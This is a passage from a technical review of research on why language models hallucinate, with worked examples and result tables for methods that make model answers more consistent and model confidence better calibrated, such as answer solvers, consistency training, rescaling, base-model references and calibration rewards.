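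Some human exams already penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Earlier research on hallucination also used penalties. The proposal is new mainly because it states the threshold in the question and would apply the scoring to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Researchers could then check its calibration by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

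Explicit Risk Thresholding, a later training method, uses the same scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as rewards, and varies the threshold at random. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that the size of these rewards gives the model little direct signal about which threshold applies. This is probably because the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of replies to the same question. If half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the rescaled rewards are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9.

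The paper's method, RLEC, instead follows a schedule of thresholds designed to make the differences easier to learn while keeping training stable. A single model trained this way learned to behave differently at different stated thresholds, for example on AIME mathematics competition problems. The paper describes this as the first success of its kind. The method may work less well for facts, because a model can check its work on a mathematics problem but can't check a birthday.

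### When any new statement is a risk

Kalai and Vempala's result leaves open whether a model could avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions this works only if the model gives no probability to statements outside its training data. They call the total probability a model gives to such statements its innovation rate. All the training data is true by assumption, so a model that produces falsehoods must have a nonzero innovation rate. Conversely, a model with a nonzero innovation rate will almost certainly give some probability to a falsehood.

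Suppose that at most one in 1,000 unseen statements can be true and that a model gives unseen statements 20% of its probability (its innovation rate). One bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that at least 19.6% of the model's output is false. This bound holds for any amount of training data, even if the model is not calibrated. A second bound holds with even higher probability but is far weaker, because it divides the innovation rate by K + 1, where K is the largest possible number of facts. With a million facts, it guarantees an error rate of at least 0.00002%.

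These results assume that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but fails where statements follow rules, as in arithmetic, because a model can correctly write a sum it has never seen. The framework also has no notion of truth independent of the source of the training data. If that source is Wikipedia, anything that doesn't appear in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

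The paper's experiments don't test the claim about facts either. Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from up to six previous ones. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that people and language models judged not to be reviews. This shows only that new sentences from weak models are often garbled.

### Arguments from computability and incompleteness

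Other researchers have offered proofs that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its training. In 2024, Xu and colleagues did this with a diagonal argument. Every language model is a computer program, and all possible programs can be put in one endless list, as can all questions. We can then choose the correct answer to each question so that the program at the same place in its list gets it wrong. If each program appears infinitely often, it gets infinitely many questions wrong.

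Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a slightly stronger version of this theorem but deny that it matters in practice. Even an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. If users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, all the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million, so a model could get all of them wrong and users would rarely see those errors.

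Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as we like. The model in their proof memorises questions and answers and returns an empty reply to anything else. Its training data must include correct answers to nearly every question users are likely to ask. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, so no one could build such a model. The proof shows only that the diagonal argument can't be the reason today's models make mistakes.

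They treat Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a separate matter that applies when the training data and the real world have different distributions, but the theorem assumes that the training text is a random sample of the same text the model should predict. The two results are consistent because they concern different amounts of data. As the training data grows to include nearly every fact users might ask about, the share of missing facts goes to zero, and so does the minimum error rate.

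The diagonal argument also requires "I don't know" to be a wrong answer to some questions. If it were always acceptable, a model could avoid error by giving that answer to every question.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem have no bearing on whether a model can get a birthday right, because it could look the birthday up in a table. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use both to argue that a model's training data is never complete, so the model can't verify everything it says, and that no program can detect every hallucination. But Gödel's theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and being unable to prove a statement doesn't force anyone to assert something false. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove. A model can correctly say so. The halting problem rules out a program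 that gives a correct verdict in every case, but a program can still answer when it is able to and abstain otherwise.

### A claim that hallucination can't be controlled

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, attributes hallucination to how a model combines what its parts have learned. The paper treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. It lists four desirable properties: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the combined answer has no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. The main theorem states that no method of combining the parts can achieve all four when the parts compete over the same fact.

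Karpowicz repeats the argument for parts that output probabilities and for a simplified transformer, with different assumptions each time. In the transformer, the amount of excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts.

The title overstates what the theorems prove. As Karpowicz acknowledges, they establish excess confidence under a chosen way of accounting for it, and an answer with excess confidence can still be true. It can also be justified to have more confidence than any part has on its own. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two independent pieces of evidence would separately make it 80% and 70% likely. A model that combined them correctly would report about 90%, because the odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 multiply to 28 to 3.

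## Methods that repair contradictions and confidence

Although a base model inevitably gets some rare facts wrong, it need not contradict itself about them or give wrong answers with 95% confidence. Researchers have tried to repair both faults by editing a model's answers, training it further and adjusting the confidence it reports. These methods mainly change how answers and probabilities fit together, unlike the cures for the reversal curse or the reasoning that helps a model recall stored facts.

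A useful repair should also work on facts and question types that the researchers didn't use to fit it. It shouldn't lower accuracy, which is a risk because the easiest way to remove contradictions is to make the model's wrong answers agree with each other. A method may also fix a model's calibration but leave its probabilities incoherent, or the reverse.

### Correcting a set of answers

BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022) correct a model's answers without changing the model. Both collect its answers to related questions and pass them to a solver, along with the model's confidence in each answer and the rules connecting the answers. The solver tries to make the answers fit the rules while keeping the total confidence in the answers it changes as low as possible. BeliefBank stores the answers in a memory and takes its rules from a prepared list. ConCoRD gets its rules from a second model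 that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, so nobody has to write them.

Suppose a model answers three questions about whales, and the rules are that no mammal is a fish and that all fish have gills. The model gives a probability of 0.9 that whales are mammals, 0.6 that they are fish and 0.2 that they have gills. Its answers are therefore "yes", "yes" and "no", which break both rules. A simple solver multiplies the probabilities of the three answers and picks the set with the highest product among those that fit the rules:

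| Mammals? | Fish? | Gills? | Fits the rules? | Product for this model | Product for a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.432 | 0.378 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | **0.288** | 0.042 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.012 | **0.108** |

The solver changes only the answer about fish, which had the least support, and all three answers are now right. The second model gives the same three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. It assigns such a high probability to whales being fish that the solver keeps this error and overturns both correct answers, leaving all three consistent but wrong.

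Accuracy therefore rises only if the model tends to assign less confidence to wrong answers than to the right answers they conflict with. That is a problem for post-trained models, which often assign nearly full confidence to their errors. The method works on any new fact that the rules cover, but it requires asking the model extra questions for every answer. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the same contradiction can return in a conversation where the solver isn't used.

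*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested a similar repair for probabilities. A linear program moved a small Qwen model's answers to the nearest coherent set, without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the program reconciled statements with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when it made two versions of the same question agree.

Forcing a model to give the same probability to different wordings of a statement can lower its accuracy even when it improves the probabilities. If a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another, the closest pair of equal probabilities is 0.4 and 0.4. The total squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but both probabilities are now below 0.5, so the model classifies the statement as false in both wordings instead of one.

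### Training paraphrases to agree

Elazar and colleagues tried to make BERT itself more consistent. They added a training term that compares the model's probabilities for the candidate answers after two paraphrases, Q₁ and Q₂:

agreement loss = Σ_k (Q₁(k) − Q₂(k)) × ln(Q₁(k)/Q₂(k))

If one wording gives Florence 0.7 and Rome 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.38. It is zero if both wordings give Florence 0.7, but also if both give it 0.1. Nothing in this term favours the truth, so the researchers combined it with ordinary training on filling in hidden words. They trained on three relations, such as the original language of a work, and tested on 25 others:

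| BERT-base | Consistency | Accuracy | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both kinds of training | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary training only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Agreement loss only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The gain in consistency carried over to new relations, and accuracy rose slightly. But nearly half of that gain came from ordinary training on sentences in the same patterns. In the last row, the model became much more consistent largely by giving the same wrong answers.

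The improvement did not carry over to answering questions about a given passage. After training on that task, the more consistent model did no better than ordinary BERT on either the original or the reworded questions. BERT-base is also tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how the same loss would affect a chatbot.

### Training on rules and endorsed answers

LoCo-LMs, which Calanzone, Teso and Vergari proposed in 2024, build logical rules into training. The loss is

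−ln(total probability of all the sets of answers that fit the rules)

For the first whale model, the five sets that fit the rules have a total probability of 0.412, so the loss is 0.89. Training lowers the loss by moving probability towards those sets, and the trained model needs no solver. But a model that was certain whales are fish with gills and not mammals would have a loss of zero, so training needs known facts as well as rules, and someone has to supply both. Calanzone and colleagues report that the gains extend to unseen facts similar to those in training.

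Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, who measured how often models reject their own answers, also proposed a way to reduce these contradictions without an answer key. A model answers questions and judges its answers, and the researchers then train it on the cases where the answer and the verdict agree. This raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, a 2023 model, from 60% to 93%, and consistency also improved on tasks that were not in the training set.

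Whether such training also raises accuracy depends on how well the model judges its own answers. Suppose 60% of its answers are right, and it endorses 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the endorsed answers are right, so the model learns from better answers than it usually gives. If it endorsed 90% of both, only 60% of the endorsed answers would be right, and training would only reinforce its existing errors.

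### Penalizing guaranteed losses

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the linear program that finds a bettor's largest guaranteed profit as a training reward, because it gives an exact score for a whole set of answers. They did not test the idea, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* did, with a loss that has three parts:

loss = error on factual questions + λ × bettor's profit + μ × squared error on known statements

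λ and μ set the weights of the last two parts. The bettor can profit when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, or when the same statement has different probabilities as a yes/no question in Russian and as a true/false question in English. In the second case, the profit is half the difference between the two probabilities.

A first experiment left out the squared error. In four training runs of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the typical profit on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the runs, the model's accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to chance. Models that collapsed either gave every statement a probability of about 0.5, or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. With the squared error included, most runs avoided this, and the averages over ten runs were much better:

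| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from chains of comparisons, which the bettor did not target | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts kept out of training | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 points but made the probabilities slightly less coherent on all three tests. Adding the other two parts removed most of the incoherence without lowering accuracy. The squared error alone reduced the profit on negation to 0.118 but did not help with the two formats, so the betting term produced the improvement there.

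The repair also carried over to a new way of expressing negation. A second model, Phi-3.5, was trained on statements beginning with the Russian for "it is not the case that". When the test used "it is false that" instead, the profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. The repair carried over less reliably to other logical relations. In the first experiment, training did not make statements joined by "and" more coherent.

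The largest model in these experiments had seven billion parameters, and one of its four training runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Adjusting λ or μ prevented the collapse in four further runs. All the statements came from templates, so the results don't show what would happen in ordinary conversation. The method also doesn't supply facts that the model lacks, and the paper points out that a coherent believer in a flat Earth offers a bettor no logical contradiction to exploit.

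A model can also appear more coherent than it is when its probabilities are extreme. Before any training, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median profit of almost zero over several kinds of logical relation, mainly because nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and such probabilities satisfy many of the rules automatically. But for mountain heights and river lengths, where its knowledge was evidently weaker, its median profit on negations and paraphrases was 0.43–0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

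### Rescaling confidence with an answer key

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It notes that calibration differs from its other examples because a model's outputs alone don't show how often the model is right.

The simplest repair therefore uses an answer key to correct the confidence afterwards. Wu and colleagues took the confidence that models stated on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and fitted a curve from stated confidence to the share of answers that were right. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 15% of the time, for example, the curve would replace 90% with 15%. The only restriction is that the curve never falls as stated confidence rises, a method called isotonic regression. They then applied it to another 1,000 questions from the same set:

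| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The score is the researchers' own measure, which penalizes confident errors heavily and gives 0 to a model that never answers. The method needs few labels. For GPT-oss-120B, using 50 labelled questions gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063, about as good as using 1,000. With ten questions, the ECE was 0.239.

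Rescaling greatly improves ECE, but the new confidence does little to help a user. Llama 3.3 was right on 19.4% of SimpleQA. If it had stated 19.4% confidence every time, its score would have been about 0.02, almost the same as after rescaling. The curve mostly corrects for the model usually being wrong on this test. If the model gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one, the curve can't reverse that order. It also changes no answers, so accuracy stays the same. A user who accepts only answers with more than 50% confidence would have to discard well over half of them.

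A correction fitted to one kind of question can also fail on another. A curve that lowers GPT-oss-120B's confidence enough for SimpleQA would lower it far too much for the medical questions in MedQA, which the model usually answers correctly.

Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled answers. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. When Tan and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 0.089 higher on other sets of questions than on the kind used to fit the constant.

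### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often well calibrated, so they can be used in place of labeled answers to correct overconfidence caused by post-training. Tan and colleagues' version, BaseCal, takes an answer written by the post-trained model and uses the base model's average probability for its tokens as the confidence. This reduced the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16 across three models and five data sets. The method requires running a second model of the same size.

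A variant that needs less computation trains a single linear layer to convert the post-trained model's final internal states into those of the base model. The layer adds negligible computation, and the average ECE was 0.19. The average was nearly the same on question sets not used to train it. The success of such a simple conversion suggests that post-training hides much of the base model's calibration without destroying it.

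BaseCal also worked on the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, where using the base model cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.044. Its main weakness is that it can only be as good as the probabilities the base model assigns to another model's answers, and those probabilities were poorly calibrated on most of the open questions.

Tan and colleagues also report that answers above any confidence threshold were more accurate with the less compute-intensive variant of BaseCal than with the original confidence. That comparison favours BaseCal, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence leaves fewer answers above the threshold. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of equal numbers of answers from each method.

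Other methods use the base model to find a single temperature for multiple-choice questions. They raise the post-trained model's temperature until its probabilities are as close as possible to the base model's. Changing the temperature doesn't change which options the model chooses. But when the two models choose different options, matching the base model's probabilities would set the temperature too high and make the post-trained model underconfident, even where post-training had corrected an error.

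An earlier method, DACA, ignores questions on which the two models disagree. Luo and colleagues found that the models' processing splits at a middle layer on such questions, and they propose Dual-Align. When the split is sharp, Dual-Align puts more weight on matching how the models' support for their answers is spread over the later layers, and less on matching the final probabilities. Dual-Align reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with labels. For Gemma 3 27B, it reduced the ECE from 0.238 to 0.052.

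*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. If the base model gives Florence 0.45 and Rome 0.40, and the post-trained model chooses Rome, the base model's relative support for that choice is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. If the average relative support from other base models is 0.7, the question gets a weight of 0.89 × 0.7 = 0.62. If the base model had given Florence 0.90 and Rome 0.05, the weight would be 0.04.

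Across 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average ECE on a set of medical exam questions from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051. The improvement is small compared with DACA's own, since the uncorrected models had ECEs of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

All these methods need the base model's weights, or at least its probabilities. Developers of the leading commercial models don't release either, so only they could use the methods on those models. Rescaling stated confidence requires only the model's replies and a short answer key, so it is the one repair an ordinary user could apply to any chatbot.

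### Rewarding accurate confidence

A third option is to train the model to state better confidence in the first place. *Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². With p at 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. An answer with a 40% chance of being right can earn at most 0.16, so the model still does best to choose the likelier answer. If the reward contained only the squared term, a model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

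This reward scores the model's confidence, whereas a reward with a stated threshold teaches a model when to abstain. A model with accurate confidence can also decide when to abstain, because it can apply any threshold.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, have the model state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, it can estimate only how likely it is to solve the problem, so they compare this number with the share of its attempts that succeed. After reasoning, they compare the new confidence with whether that particular answer was right. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems and also tested them on trivia. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning (or, for the untrained model and the older methods, of their only confidence):

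| Test | Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

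The mathematics results slightly overstate the performance of all the trained models, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same questions they tested it on. The trivia results don't have this problem, and they show that training on mathematics also improved calibration on factual questions. The improvement was only partial on SimpleQA, where the models got about 5% of the questions right. If the smaller model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on SimpleQA was still around 35% after CALIBER.

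Unlike rescaling, this training made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.60 before training to 0.86 with CALIBER. A low ECE does not guarantee this separation. On mathematics, one method in the comparison, which elicited confidence only before reasoning, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance.

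With CALIBER, accuracy was one to two percentage points lower on mathematics than with the correctness reward alone, and about the same on SimpleQA. With RLCR, accuracy was much lower in one case. The larger model answered 42.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly after RLCR, compared with 59.9% after training for correctness only and 58.0% after CALIBER.

No one has published results for the repairs in this section on the leading models of late 2026. The largest models tested are open ones, such as GPT-oss-120B for rescaling and Qwen2.5 72B for base-model references. Developers may use similar rewards privately.

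### Whether one repair fixes the other property

In the most direct test, Matta and colleagues applied common methods for reducing calibration error and then checked whether the confidences obeyed the rules of probability. Calibration improved, but violations of those rules did not decrease. Training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning made confidence more useful but not coherent.

Rescaling applies a correction curve to each probability separately, without using the probability of the answer it should agree with. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to one statement and 0.1 to its negation, but 0.9 to another statement and 0.6 to its negation. To make both pairs sum to 1, the curve would have to replace 0.1 and 0.6 with the same number, which would erase a difference that may be informative.

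Real errors also go in both directions. The probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for a label and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. Li, He and Li found that the average sum differed from 1 by only 0.054, because some sums were too high and others too low. Correcting every sum by 0.054 would still leave an average gap of at least 0.068.

Training with rewards may make a model's confidences more consistent than rescaling does, because it trains the model on each answer separately. RLCR brought a model's confidences in competing answers closer to a total of 1, although its reward has no term for that total. If one answer is right 60% of the time, its rivals can be right at most 40% of the time, so a model that learned the right confidence for every answer would also have consistent confidences. *CALIBER* does not report whether its models' confidences satisfy any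 such constraint.

A model's incoherence can help repair its calibration. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) observes that models are suggestible about unfamiliar topics and will express confidence in several incompatible answers. Its method, DINCo, has the model write plausible alternatives to its answer, asks separately for its confidence in each, and uses the total to scale down the original confidence.

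In a simplified version, a model might state a confidence of 0.9 that one composer was born in Florence, but also 0.8 for Rome and 0.7 for Naples. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 2.4 gives 0.375. For a more famous composer, it might state 0.9 for Florence and 0.05 for each of the other cities, which gives 0.90. No correction curve could separate the two answers, because both have a stated confidence of 0.9, but the confidence in the alternatives shows that the first answer is a guess.

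The method requires one extra query for each alternative and no answer key. The queries must be separate because the warning sign disappears when all the options appear in the same prompt. In the paper's tests, separate queries gave better calibration than one query about all the options.
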